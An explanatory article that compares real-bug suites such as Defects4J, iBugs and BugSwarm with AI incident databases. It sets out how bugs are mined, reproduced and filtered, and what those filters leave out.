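# Real-Bug Suites and AI Failure Datasets: Do Realism and Reproducibility Filters Carry Over?

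## What are real-bug suites and AI incident collections, and why compare them?

A real-bug suite is a library of bugs that programmers accidentally introduced into working software, stored so that other people can run them. Each entry, or artifact, contains the buggy program, the version its developers fixed, some tests, and instructions for building both versions. Researchers use these suites to test tools that find or fix bugs. The best known is Defects4J, which dates from 2014 and draws on open-source Java programs. An AI incident collection is a newer kind of archive that publicly lists events in which an AI system in use allegedly harmed somebody or nearly did. People keep both to learn from failures. But a bug enters a suite like Defects4J only after developers have fixed it and a test has reproduced it, while an AI incident can enter a collection even if nobody knows what went wrong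 inside the system.

### Faults, failures and tests

Suppose a web shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more and charges €5 on anything smaller. A programmer writes this:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The fault is in the comparison, which reads "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The shop can run for months without harm because few baskets come to exactly €50. When one does, the customer pays €5 for delivery that should have been free. That wrong charge is a failure, meaning observed wrong behaviour, whether or not anyone has traced the cause.

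The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper places an error between a fault and a failure. An error is a wrong state inside the system, such as a fee of 5 stored in memory before anybody has paid it. A fault that causes no error is dormant. The paper defines a failure fairly precisely, as a departure from correct service. It defines a fault more cautiously, as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the cause was. In the shop, that takes one glance at the code, but even there someone could argue that the owner meant "over €50" all along and the fault lies in the web page that made the promise.

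To notice a failure, someone or something has to decide what the right answer was. Testers call this the oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the problem as telling the desired behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be wrong. Where no automatic oracle exists, a human has to do it. The shop's own promise is an easy oracle. The programmer can turn it into a test that calls the function with 50 and checks that the fee is 0. A test like this, which fails on the faulty program and passes once the programmer corrects the comparison, is called a triggering test. A test with an €80 basket passes before and after the correction, so it gives no information about this fault, though it may still be a good test.

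A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. Suppose the shop also prints the date on each receipt, and a test reads the clock, requests a receipt and checks that the two dates match. The test nearly always passes, but it fails if midnight falls between reading the clock and printing the receipt. This makes it a poor triggering test, because a failure before the repair and a pass afterwards might reflect only the time of day.

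### From planted bugs to real ones

Two families of tools account for much of the demand for bug suites. Fault localization tools rank the parts of a program by how likely each is to contain the fault, and automated repair tools propose a fix. Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* that both take much the same input: a defective program and a set of tests, at least one of which is a triggering test. Researchers need a shared set of bugs because, if every inventor tried their tool on bugs of their own choosing, nobody could tell whether a tool did well because it was better or because its bugs were easier. When Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) released their first 357 bugs from five programs in *Defects4J*, they complained that testing studies might not be comparable, reproducible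 or typical of practice. They thought this was partly because researchers seldom used real bugs, which are laborious to extract.

Researchers usually planted bugs by hand instead. The classic example is a set of seven C programs from Siemens Corporate Research. Hutchins, Foster and colleagues (1994) assembled it for *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria*, which compared two ways of measuring how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. They would have preferred faults recorded during the development of production software, but had little information about any. So ten people, mostly working without knowing about each other's work, planted faults that matched their experience of real programs. The programs ran from 141 to 512 lines, and most of the faults changed a single line. Planting faults was convenient because the original program,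 presumed correct, served as the oracle for every faulty copy.

Hutchins and her co-workers then screened the faults they had planted, keeping only those detected by at least 3 and at most 350 of the test cases they had written for the program. They dropped more than 55 faults as too hard to detect and more than 113 as too easy, which left 130. This screening was right for their experiment, because a fault that every set of tests catches, or that none does, cannot reveal a difference between two methods. They also warned that their faults did not necessarily represent the ones found in practice. The Siemens programs were not designed for evaluating fault localization, but they became the most-used dataset in older evaluations of it, according to the 2018 account of Just, Parnin and their co-authors.

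The Software-artifact Infrastructure Repository (SIR) made programs publicly available in several versions, with known bugs and test suites. By 2007 it offered six Java and thirteen C programs. In *Extraction of Bug Localization Benchmarks from History*, Dallmeier and Zimmermann (2007) objected that the programs were small, averaging about 11,000 lines, and that people had planted almost all of the bugs, so a good result on SIR might not transfer to a real project. They thought planted bugs were likely to differ from real ones, though they did not measure how much, and built an alternative.

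That alternative was iBugs. When developers store a change, they often write a message like "Fixed 42233", where the number refers to a bug report. Dallmeier and Zimmermann searched for such messages, took the versions of the program just before and just after each fix, and tried to build both and run the tests. They used AspectJ, a compiler of about 75,000 lines with more than five years of history. The search found 489 candidate bug reports. They dropped four false matches, 67 reports that involved no change to the source code, 12 where the two versions would not compile, and 37 where the test suites would not compile. That left 369 real bugs, 223 of which came with a test that the developers had supplied alongside the fix. Gathering real bugs this way is slow. The iBugs project page later added 32 from Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, and eight from JodaTime.

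Defects4J followed seven years after iBugs and required each bug to have a test that triggers it. Many more datasets have appeared since. In *From Bugs to Benchmarks*, Zhu, Furth and colleagues (2025) searched four bibliographic databases for peer-reviewed papers published before January 2025, screened 23,057 of them, and identified 151 datasets of software defects. Java is the most common language, with 57 datasets, followed by C and C++ with 52 and Python with 39. A hundred of the datasets contain functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and 48 contain security vulnerabilities. Only 11 contain concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program run at once and often appear on one run but not the next. Fourteen datasets concern machine-learning software.

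The figure of 151 counts defect datasets, a wider category than real-bug suites. Some of these datasets offer only written descriptions or code fragments that nobody can run, and a few contain planted faults. The survey also leaves out preprints and everything since 2024. Still, the figure gives a fair idea of how much effort has gone into the method. People who grade language models that do software engineering now depend on the method too. Zhu and colleagues note that SWE-bench, a dataset of this family, is widely used for that purpose.

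### Records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, are among the best-known AI incident collections. Both group reports about the same event under one heading, and most of those reports are news articles, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules and defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. One of its sample records concerns the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a bankruptcy case. Such a record has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for which system was involved,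 who built it, who used it and who was harmed. The sources are attached, but there is no field for a means of running the system again.

That omission makes sense given the collection's purpose. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives its goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that such records help people identify causes and hold someone accountable. The model is accident investigation, and the AI Incident Database cites the example of air travel, where decades of work on safety systems and training have cut deaths per passenger mile by a factor of 81 since 1970.

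A bug suite, by contrast, is for testing tools under controlled conditions. Researchers need to know in advance where each bug is, and they learn this from the developers' fix. A tool succeeds if it points to the line that the developers changed. (This assumes that the bug is where the fix was made, as Dallmeier and Zimmermann state.) The editor of an incident collection has no such answer to start from, and often keeps a record so that someone may work out later what went wrong. Hutchins and her co-workers could discard faults that hardly any test could catch without losing anything they needed, but an incident collection that followed the same rule would lose some of the entries its readers most need.

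The comparison is still worth making because someone will eventually claim to know why an AI system did harm, or to have changed the system so that it won't do so again. The natural way to check such a claim is to reproduce the failure, remove the supposed cause and see whether the failure goes away, as a triggering test does for a bug.

### Two filters, not one

Suites in the style of Defects4J screen their candidates with two separate filters. A realism filter admits a case only if it came from real use or development and the entry represents it faithfully. A reproducibility filter admits a case only if other people can make the failure happen again. *BugSwarm* (2019), a later dataset of failures and fixes, applies a stricter reproducibility filter, which requires that the failure persist through changes to libraries, compilers and even the operating system.

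A case can pass the realism filter and fail the reproducibility filter. Of the 369 AspectJ bugs in iBugs, 146 came without a test. These bugs were real, since the developers repaired every one, but nothing in their entries makes the failure occur. Even a supplied test may not trigger the failure. When Dallmeier and Zimmermann tried their own localization tool on 74 of the bugs, they had to exclude 30 because the associated tests did not fail on the faulty version.

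A Siemens fault is the opposite case. Anyone with the program and the test cases can make it fail, even in ten years, but no programmer ever made that mistake in real work.

Whether a bug passes the reproducibility filter depends partly on how much work somebody has put in. Just, Parnin and their co-authors examined the original user reports for 118 of the Defects4J bugs. In 12 cases, the user had supplied either no test or one that did not fail. The developers still fixed these bugs and wrote the triggering tests that now qualify them for the suite.

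Editors of the AI Incident Database already apply a kind of realism filter. Atherton and McGregor tell them to presume against including benchmark failures that stay inside testing and security demonstrations that lead to no real-world harm or credible near harm. Some of these excluded cases would be among the easiest to repeat. The filter is looser than a bug suite's in one respect, because the editors record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim, whereas a developer who fixes a bug at least admits that something was wrong. The editors apply no reproducibility filter. For example, the database can include the Sullivan & Cromwell record without the prompt, the model version or any evidence that the same request would produce the same errors twice.

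Defects4J could require both realism and reproducibility because developers had already found and fixed each bug, and an ordinary program usually behaves the same way when given the same input. The cause of an AI incident, however, is often unknown, and a language model can answer the same request well on one run and badly on the next. It is unclear whether the filters that made bug suites useful would also select the AI incidents most worth studying, or would mainly discard the events that the collections exist to keep.

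## How does a bug get into Defects4J and the suites that followed it?

A bug gets into Defects4J by passing a series of checks, some done by scripts and the rest by people reading code. Just and colleagues set three requirements in 2014. First, a developer must have labelled the change as a bug fix, and the fix must alter source code. Second, at least one test must fail on the faulty version and pass on the fixed one. Third, the two versions must differ only by the bug fix.

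The procedure is easiest to follow with a particular bug in hand. Math-70 comes from Commons Math, an open-source Java library of mathematical routines, and it sits in a routine that finds where a function crosses zero. The routine starts from an interval with the function positive at one end and negative at the other. It halves the interval, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats until the interval is tiny. This technique, bisection, has no use for a starting guess. But one version of the method accepts a guess anyway, alongside the function `f` and the two ends of the interval, and all it has to do is drop the guess and pass the rest along. Slightly shortened, the faulty code was:

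```java
double solve(UnivariateRealFunction f, double min, double max, double initial) {
    return solve(min, max);
}
```

The programmer dropped the guess and dropped `f` with it. Without `f`, the solver falls back on whatever function somebody stored in it when creating it. If nobody stored one, the program crashes. If somebody stored a different function, the method quietly solves that one instead, which is arguably worse. The fix restores the missing input:

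```java
    return solve(f, min, max);
```

### Finding the repair

Defects4J finds bug fixes much as iBugs did, by searching commit messages, the notes developers attach to each stored change, for bug-report numbers. Under its bug-mining instructions, these numbers come from the project's issue tracker, a public list of reported problems. The search pattern depends on each project's conventions. For Commons Math it is "MATH-" followed by digits, and for the testing library Mockito it is "Fix" or "Fixes" followed by a number.

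Math-70 is easy to find because the commit message for its fix mentions a crash in this method and the issue number MATH-369. The developer luc (2010) committed the fix on 3 May 2010 in *Revision 940565*.

Starting from issue numbers guards against researchers deciding for themselves what a bug is. Anyone who browses old code for suspicious lines will tend to find the sort that their own tool handles. Here, somebody on the project had to file an issue and somebody had to fix the bug. But Just and colleagues found that developers also label other changes as bug fixes, including corrections to documentation, test data and build settings, so a script discards any commit that doesn't change the source code. The commit for MATH-369 changed the solver, its tests and the project's change log, and only the solver counts towards this rule.

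The current rules from Just and colleagues also require developers to have made the whole fix in one commit, so every bug has a definite version before the fix and another after it. If a repair took three commits over two months, other people's changes would probably be mixed in with it.

### Building and running both versions

The next step is to try to compile and test the program as it stood immediately before and after the fixing commit. This can be difficult with old software. Over ten years, the Apache Commons libraries switched from one build tool to another and back, while their developers renamed packages and moved source directories. Just and colleagues wrote adapter files for each program so that the same commands would work on every version. Some versions depend on libraries that no longer exist, and the instructions allow bug miners to drop those versions.

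Without this step, a broken set-up could be mistaken for a bug. If a library is missing, every test that needs it fails for reasons unrelated to the program's own code.

A script then runs the tests on the fixed version and removes every test that fails there. In 2014, most program versions had at least one such test. These tests fail even after the bug is fixed, so counting their failures on the faulty version would make almost any change look like a bug fix. The script then runs the remaining tests on the faulty version, and any test that fails is a candidate triggering test.

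For Math-70 the triggering test is `testMath369`, named after the issue. An adapted version of it survives in Hipparchus, a later library descended from Commons Math. In simplified form:

```java
BisectionSolver solver = new BisectionSolver();
double root = solver.solve(new Sin(), 3.0, 3.2, 3.1);
assertEquals(Math.PI, root, solver.getAbsoluteAccuracy());
```

The sine function crosses zero at π, about 3.1416, between 3.0 and 3.2. The last line is the oracle, which passes if the answer is within the solver's stated accuracy of π. On the faulty version, the program crashes on the second line, before it reaches the oracle, because this solver has no stored function.

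Just and colleagues exclude flaky tests, meaning those that fail intermittently on either version. They also require that a triggering failure be neither random nor dependent on the order in which the tests run. Order matters when one test changes a setting and the change makes a later test fail. They run everything on Java 11 with the time zone set to Los Angeles, and warn that unexpected tests fail in other time zones.

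A person then reads the stack trace of each failure, which lists the method calls in progress when the test stopped. According to the instructions, a failed assertion usually means the program itself failed, while a missing file or class usually points to a problem with the set-up. The test for Math-70 crashes, as it would on a badly configured machine, but the stack trace shows that the crash comes from inside the solver.

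### Cutting the change down by hand

A commit that fixes one bug may also rename a method, add a feature and correct the indentation. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, can easily take up more lines than the fix. In Math-70, isolating the fix only requires removing the new test and the change-log entry, which leaves the one line above.

Collections-19 is a messier case. The bug is in a class of compound keys, each of which stores a number, its hash code, computed from the key's parts. The developers fixed it by adding a method that recomputes the hash code when Java loads a saved key. They also moved the existing computation into its own method so that two places could call it, and edited comments, import statements and modifiers. Defects4J's *Patch Minimization Guide* works through this example and keeps only the new loading method as the bug fix.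 Moving the computation didn't change what the code does, so the maintainers leave the moved code in both the buggy and fixed versions.

The Defects4J maintainers create the faulty version by taking the fixed program and applying the minimized fix in reverse, which puts the bug back in. Any change left out of the minimized fix stays in the faulty version. The faulty version of Collections-19 therefore contains a separate helper method that the program didn't have when it was originally faulty.

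Just and colleagues explain the purpose with the example of a tool that writes tests automatically. Suppose the fixed version also adds a new feature, and the tool writes a test for it. The test fails on the old version because the feature is missing, and the researchers wrongly credit the tool with detecting the bug. This can't happen when both versions have the feature.

Some of the guide's rules for what to keep are less obvious. Collections-6 contains six similar changes in different parts of the program, and only one affects the triggering test. The maintainers keep all six because the developers' tests may not cover every repair. In Closure-140, a JavaScript compiler bug, some deleted lines look irrelevant. The same tests fail whether or not the patch includes those lines, but with different results, so the lines stay. After each edit, a script checks that everything still compiles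 and that the list of triggering tests hasn't changed.

A project proposal from Porto's engineering faculty, FEUP (2025), estimates that this work takes hundreds of hours and calls it error-prone. In *BugBuilder*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared 350 patches extracted by their tool with the handmade ones in Defects4J. The two differed in 16 cases, and when Jiang and her colleagues inspected these, they found that 12 of the handmade patches were missing part of the fix. That is about 3% of the patches compared, so manual isolation was mostly accurate for these bugs. However, the comparison covered only commits that the tool could untangle, and the rest may be harder for people too.

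A bug that passes these checks is given a number in the database. Anyone can then use a single command to fetch the buggy version or the fixed one, which for bug 70 in Commons Math are labeled 70b and 70f. The record also lists the original revisions, the isolated patch, the tests that trigger the bug and their stack traces.

### From 357 bugs to 854

The first release of Defects4J had 357 bugs, including 133 from the Closure Compiler and 106 from Commons Math. By 2018 it had 395 bugs, from six projects instead of five. Just and colleagues listed 835 bugs from 17 projects in version 2.0.0. Version 3.0.1 has 854, plus 10 retired bugs that can no longer be reproduced because newer releases of Java behave differently.

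The last of these increases did not come from mining new bugs. Both versions contain 864 bugs, counting active and retired ones. In the later version, 24 retired bugs from Commons Collections became active again and five bugs from other projects were retired. Four programs, the Closure Compiler, JacksonDatabind, Commons Math and jsoup, supply 483 of the 854 active bugs, or 57%.

### Why the fix is evidence of a cause

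In Defects4J, the fixed version of a program serves as an experimental control for the faulty one. Both run the same tests on the same release of Java in the same time zone, and their source code differs only in the isolated fix. When `testMath369` crashes on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one, the missing `f` is therefore the only difference that can explain it. If the versions differed in a hundred ways, the test results would be little help in identifying the fault.

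This reasoning holds only if the test result is stable. Suppose a flaky test fails half the time on any version of the program. If it runs once on each version, it has a one in four chance (½ × ½) of failing on the faulty version and passing on the fixed one. A suite built from thousands of commits would include many such coincidences. If the test must fail all five runs on the faulty version and pass all five on the fixed version, the chance drops to (¼)⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

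The control is also limited because it shows only that a change stops one particular failure. A programmer could replace the faulty line of Math-70 with `return Math.PI;` and `testMath369` would pass, because it checks only one answer. Confidence that the program is now correct depends on the developers' judgement and their other tests. With a fix like Collections-6, the failing test confirms that the patch as a whole matters, but it would pass even if five of the patch's six parts were useless.

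The comparison also doesn't prove that the bug could only be fixed in that place. The Commons Math developers could have made the method store `f` in the solver first and then call the two-input version. That repair would be uglier, but it would work, and it would put the "fault" on a different line. Researchers who score a localization tool by whether it finds the line the developers changed are relying on the experiment and on a convention that the fault is where the developers fixed it. The convention is reasonable for most purposes, but the experiment gives firmer evidence that the change removes the failure than that the fault is on that line.

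### A cleaner case than the developer had

A tool that runs on Defects4J starts with a failing test, while a developer who picks up a bug report usually has a description of something going wrong in a large program and may have no failing test. In *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2025) determined when 1,655 triggering tests for 809 bugs appeared. They left out only JFreeChart, whose developers did not use the version-control system Git.

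| When developers wrote or changed the triggering test | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it after the bug report | 872 | 53% |
| Wrote it after the report, then revised it | 44 | 2% |
| Had it already, but changed it between the report and the end of the repair | 362 | 22% |
| Had it already and left it alone | 377 | 23% |

Rafi and colleagues read the 362 changes to existing tests and judged that 357 made the test reproduce the bug. One example is CLI-51, a bug that made a library for reading command-line options mistake the value "-something" for another option. No test was failing when the bug was reported. The developers wrote a test for the bug as part of the repair, using the value from the report, and named it `BugCLI51Test`.

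Math-70's history looks similar. The commit that repaired the solver also changed its test file, and the test includes the issue number. Whoever wrote that test very likely already knew what was wrong.

Defects4J passes the realism filter in that programmers made and fixed its bugs in the course of real work. But in most cases the developer never started, as the tools do, from code that already contained the irrelevant changes and a test that exposed the bug. Just and his co-authors chose this setup deliberately because they wanted controlled experiments. Measuring how much it improves the tools' results would require separate evidence.

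### Letting machines do the collecting

Hand isolation limits how fast a suite can grow, and four later Java suites automate more of the work. Each gives up something different.

Of the later suites, *Bugs.jar*, by Saha, Lyu and colleagues, follows the Defects4J procedure most closely. They chose eight large Apache projects, partly because four of the six programs then in Defects4J were libraries and they wanted a wider range of software. They searched commit messages for issue numbers and kept the issues that the tracker listed as type "Bug". As in Defects4J, they removed tests that failed on the fixed version, reversed the fix and looked for a test that now failed. They repeated this ten times and dropped any bug that didn't cause a test to fail consistently. Two of them then read every remaining report to check that it described an actual bug, which left 1,158 bugs in the suite.

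BugSwarm draws on continuous integration instead of bug reports. In continuous integration, an outside service rebuilds and tests a project every time somebody changes it. BugSwarm used Travis-CI, which kept a log of each build. A script looks for a failed build followed directly by a passing one on the same line of development, and treats the difference between them as the fix. *BugSwarm* reports 3,091 such pairs in Java and Python. For each pair, BugSwarm's tools try to recreate both builds inside a Docker image, a package containing the program and the libraries, compilers and operating-system files it needs.

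BugSwarm tries to reproduce each pair five times. Unlike the other suites, it keeps pairs that reproduce on only some attempts and labels them flaky. Zhu and Rubio-González, in *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*, counted 146 flaky pairs among 1,941 Java artifacts.

The BugSwarm method finds failures that never had an issue number, including mistakes in configuration files, which Defects4J rules out. But it gives less control over what changes between the failing and passing versions. Many of the builds test a pull request, which is a change that a contributor proposes to a project's owners. Travis-CI temporarily merges the proposal with the current main program and tests the result. In the example that *BugSwarm* uses to explain the process, a contributor's second attempt fails and the third passes, but the main program changed between the two. The passing version therefore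 contains other people's changes as well as the contributor's correction. The mistakes are genuine, but the script accepts pull requests that the owners never merged, so some of the bugs never reached a user.

BEARS also draws on Travis-CI builds but is smaller, with 251 artifacts from 72 projects. It includes a pair of consecutive versions if the earlier one fails at least one test and the later one fails none. Its creators ran each pair twice and excluded pairs with flaky tests.

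Running a test two, five or ten times gives very different chances of detecting flakiness when the test fails almost always. Suppose a test fails on the faulty version nine times out of ten and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails in both of two runs, and so looks reliable, is 0.9², or 81%. With five runs the figure is 59%, and with ten it is still 35%. Tests that fail about half the time can be caught with far fewer runs.

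Jiang and colleagues point out that Bugs.jar, BugSwarm and BEARS all take the developers' whole change as the fix, including any refactoring. For their own suite, GrowingBugs, they tried to automate the isolation of the fix too. Their tool, BugBuilder, first detects common refactorings in a bug-fixing commit and applies them to the old version, so that both versions share them. It then lists the remaining changes and tries every combination. Ten changes give 1,023 combinations, so the tool treats a whole added or deleted line as one change where it can. It keeps a combination if the program compiles, still passes its old tests and passes at least one of the new tests that the old version failed.

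If exactly one combination of changes survives, BugBuilder takes it as the fix. If several do, it applies two rules of thumb. It prefers the combination that includes repeated copies of the same correction, for the same reason the Defects4J maintainers keep all six changes in Collections-6. It also drops extra changes that appear to make no difference, provided the tests exercise them. If neither rule identifies a single fix, it produces no patch. BugBuilder produced patches for 350 (43%) of 809 Defects4J commits, and only four of those patches contained changes that didn't belong in the fix.

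Jiang et al. reported 1,491 bugs from 169 Java applications in 2023, and the growingBugs project page now lists 1,911. Some of these are already in Defects4J. The list includes JFreeChart and the Closure Compiler with the same totals and bug numbers as Defects4J, including the gaps where Defects4J retired an entry.

### Four meanings of "reproduced"

These suites also differ in what counts as reproducing a bug. Each includes some record of the original failure, such as a list of failing tests or a build log. Zhu and Rubio-González sorted the suites into levels by how closely a new run must match that record. All the levels assume that no test fails on the fixed version. The table uses the example of a bug whose record lists two failing tests, A and B.

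| Level | What must happen on the faulty version | A run that passes here but not at the next level | Suites that use it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failing test | At least one test fails | Only A fails | Bugs.jar, BEARS |
| Same number | As many tests fail as in the record | A and C fail | None |
| Same names | The failing tests are the ones in the record | A and B fail, but the build ends with a different status | Defects4J, GrowingBugs |
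| Same build status | The names match, and so does the overall result of the build (passed, failed or stopped with an error) | – | BugSwarm |

Under the loosest level, "any failing test", a bug could count as reproduced even if its original triggering test now passes on the faulty version, because an unrelated flaky test might fail there and then pass on the fixed version. The original builders took trouble to avoid this mistake, and it seems to be rare. When Zhu and Rubio-González reran 4,638 artifacts from the five suites in July 2022, only 18 had a failing test but the wrong number or names of failing tests. Ten of the 18 lacked an expected failure, and eight had an unexpected one. Build status made more difference, since 148 of the 1,387 BugSwarm artifacts that matched by name did not match on status.

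None of the four levels compares the reason for the failure. Even under the strictest, Math-70 would count as reproduced if `testMath369` failed because of a broken sine function, as long as the test passed on the fixed version. This is unlikely because a broken sine function would make the test fail on the fixed version too.

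## Which real bugs do the filters leave out?

A finished suite contains only the bugs that passed its checks, so other evidence is needed to find out what is missing. BugSwarm provides candidate counts for every stage, and bug trackers also list the reports that never led to a fix.

### From 447,790 candidates to 3,091

BugSwarm's builders searched 670 projects with long histories on Travis-CI, half of them in Java and half in Python. They looked for a failed job followed by a passing one. A job is the part of a build that tests the code in one particular set-up, so the same build might have one job for Python 2.7 and another for Python 3.0. Of about 10.2 million jobs, 2.5 million had failed. The counts in *BugSwarm* show how many pairs remained after each step:

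| Requirement | Pairs left | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A failed job, then a passing one | 447,790 | 100% |
| Both versions of the code still available | 261,633 | 58% |
| The jobs originally ran in Docker | 183,094 | 41% |
| The original Docker image still available | 101,265 | 23% |
| The builders had time to try the pair | 55,586 | 12% |
| The pair reproduced at least once in five attempts | 3,091 | 0.7% |

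The final figure is a little low because the builders had not yet tried 45,679 pairs. Of the pairs they tried, 5.6% reproduced. If the rest reproduced at the same rate, the final share would rise to about 1.3%.

Most of these losses have little to do with the bugs themselves, and they can affect simple bugs as easily as subtle ones. The builders read the logs of 100 pairs (200 jobs) that had failed to reproduce. In 59 jobs a library would not install, in 57 a link was dead or the network failed, and in 38 the Travis-CI program that writes the build script failed.

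The losses still change the sample. Pull requests supplied 56% of the candidates but only 34% of the pairs the builders could try, mainly because developers often squash a pull request's successive versions into one, which erases the version that failed. The sample is also concentrated, and ten of the 160 projects supplied 47% of the artifacts.

Reproducibility filters can also exclude bugs that depend on timing. BugSwarm's builders suspected that some of the pairs they recorded as unreproducible were flaky, and that five runs had been too few to show it. If a failure occurs on one run in 20, five runs will miss it 77% of the time (0.95⁵). More runs would catch more of these failures, but a suite that requires a consistent failure, as Defects4J does, would still exclude these bugs.

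### How few suit a repair tool

In *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair*, Durieux and Abreu (2019) concluded that researchers could use 112 of BugSwarm's 3,091 artifacts (3.6%) to evaluate fault localization and program repair tools.

They began with the 2,949 pairs that had reproduced on all five attempts. Many of these shared a faulty version with another pair, and removing the repeats left 1,767. Of those, 1,062 had failed a test. Most of the others had broken a style rule, failed to compile or failed to generate documentation. In one, the style checker had flagged an unnecessary `public`. Some developers had also got their builds to pass by switching off the failing test rather than repairing the code.

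Durieux and Abreu also required that the fix change only source code and leave the tests alone. After all the filters, 163 pairs remained. They read each one and judged that 112 fixed a bug and 40 did not, with 11 undecided. (The paper's own summary of this step gives 146 pairs and 99 bug fixes, and doesn't explain the difference.)

Those last two requirements are strict. The commit that repaired Math-70 would fail both, and Defects4J can include the bug because its maintainers isolated the fix by hand. The 112 are therefore the artifacts that researchers can use without such manual work. Doing that work on the rest would probably make more of them usable.

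Two of BugSwarm's builders, Tomassi and Rubio-González (2019), replied in *A Note About* that many of the repeats were the same code tested in several set-ups, which they had included deliberately, and that the review had overestimated the required disk space by 63%. They didn't recalculate the 112. Their main argument was that users can select the artifacts that suit their tools, and that a dataset limited to problems today's tools can handle would not advance the field. This is a fair defence of collecting broadly, but it does not make BugSwarm a large suite for testing repair tools, and a researcher who used all 3,091 artifacts for that purpose would get misleading results.

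### Bugs that developers could not reproduce

These suites cannot include bugs that nobody has fixed, because there is no fixed version to compare with the faulty one. Many of these bugs stay unfixed because developers can't reproduce them.

*Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) examined 188,319 bug reports from five open-source projects and one company. Developers had marked 17% of them as non-reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4% at the company to 28% for Firefox. Only about 2% of the non-reproducible reports later led to a code change.

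To find out why, the researchers classified 1,643 of these reports by hand:

| Why developers could not reproduce the problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Another change had already fixed it | 45% |
| The reporter's machine, software or settings were different | 24% |
| The report lacked necessary details | 14% |
| The reporter expected something the program was not meant to do | 12% |
| The failure came and went | 3% |
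| Other reasons, such as a mistake by the reporter | 2% |

These percentages are a rough guide. The company supplied 39% of the reports in the sample but only 2% of all the non-reproducible ones.

Leaving out the 12% of reports that rested on a misunderstanding does no harm to a bug suite. The largest group is more of a problem, because many of its reports described real bugs that were fixed as a side effect of other work. One Firefox developer closed a report as non-reproducible because nobody knew which change had fixed the bug. Without a commit that names the report, neither iBugs nor Defects4J could have found that bug. In other cases the developers knew which change had fixed the bug, so it may be in a suite under a different report's number.

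Failures tied to one machine are hard to reproduce even when the report is good. *Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2022) describes a complaint that Firefox ran slower than Chrome. A developer tried both browsers on a 24-core desktop and found Firefox quite a bit faster. Private data causes a similar problem. If Firefox fails on Netflix, a developer without a Netflix account may be unable to reproduce the failure, and the user can't safely attach a password to a public report.

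Rahman and his colleagues studied 576 more recent reports from the core of Firefox and the Java tools in Eclipse, a program for writing software. They attributed 26% of the Firefox cases to intermittent failures, but under 3% of the Eclipse ones. The 2014 figure of 3% is therefore a poor guide to any particular program. A browser loads, draws and plays many things at once, so timing errors probably have more chances to occur. A suite drawn mainly from libraries that do one calculation at a time would contain few such errors even without a reproducibility filter.

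Failing to reproduce a bug is also poor evidence that it is harmless. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues cite a security hole that let anyone post on other Facebook users' walls. The finder reported it, but Facebook's engineers replied that they could not act on a report without enough detail to reproduce the issue. The hole was real, and the finder later exposed it.

### Repairs without a test or a label

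A bug may be impossible to include even if developers have fixed it. For example, Defects4J's filters would exclude the 40% of AspectJ bugs in iBugs that came without a test.

BugSwarm has almost the opposite gap. It searches for a failing build followed by a passing one, so it misses bugs that no test caught before the fix. When a developer commits a fix together with the first test that exposes the bug, the previous build may well have passed. Math-70 was fixed this way. Defects4J is well suited to catching such bugs, so a bug missing from one suite may still be found by the other's method.

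However, Defects4J first has to find the repair, and it relies on developers to put the report's number in the commit message. *Fair and Balanced?* (Bird, Bachmann and colleagues, 2009) measured how often developers do this. The share of fixed bugs that could be linked to a commit ranged from 8% in the office suite OpenOffice to 55% in NetBeans, another program for writing software. The search method caused few of these gaps, since the researchers read 1,500 messages it had left unlinked and found only six that it should have linked.

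In the Apache web server, 63% of the fixed bugs rated minor were linked to their repairs, compared with only 15% of those rated "blocker", the most severe grade. The trend was the same in Eclipse and in Gnome, a desktop system for Linux. The researchers had expected developers to label the repairs of serious bugs more carefully. Linked repairs also tended to come from more experienced people. In Eclipse, the person who closed a linked bug had typically closed 457 bugs before it, compared with 188 for fixed bugs in general.

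AspectJ, the source of the original iBugs suite, was an exception. Bird and colleagues found no evidence of bias by severity or experience there, though they had only 343 linked bugs. They showed that finding candidate bugs the way Defects4J does can under-represent serious bugs, and that the direction of the bias may surprise users. They did not study the programs in Defects4J, so they did not show that the suite itself has this bias.

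A bug tracker lists every bug marked as fixed, so researchers can compare the severity of linked and unlinked bugs. But nobody has a full list of the commits that fixed the unlinked ones. Bird and colleagues concluded that without such a list, researchers cannot know whether the linked code changes are typical. For someone testing a repair tool, the code changes matter at least as much as the severity ratings.

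### Reports that were not bugs

Bug tracker labels can also let in reports that aren't about bugs. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, spent 725 hours classifying 7,401 reports from five Java projects, all of which the developers had marked as fixed. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as a request for a feature, an improvement or a change to the documentation. As a result, 39% of the source files that researchers would have counted as defective had never had a bug.

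Mistakes in the other direction were much rarer. Only 2.8% of the reports filed as feature requests were actually bugs, so a suite that accepts only reports labeled "bug" loses few real bugs this way.

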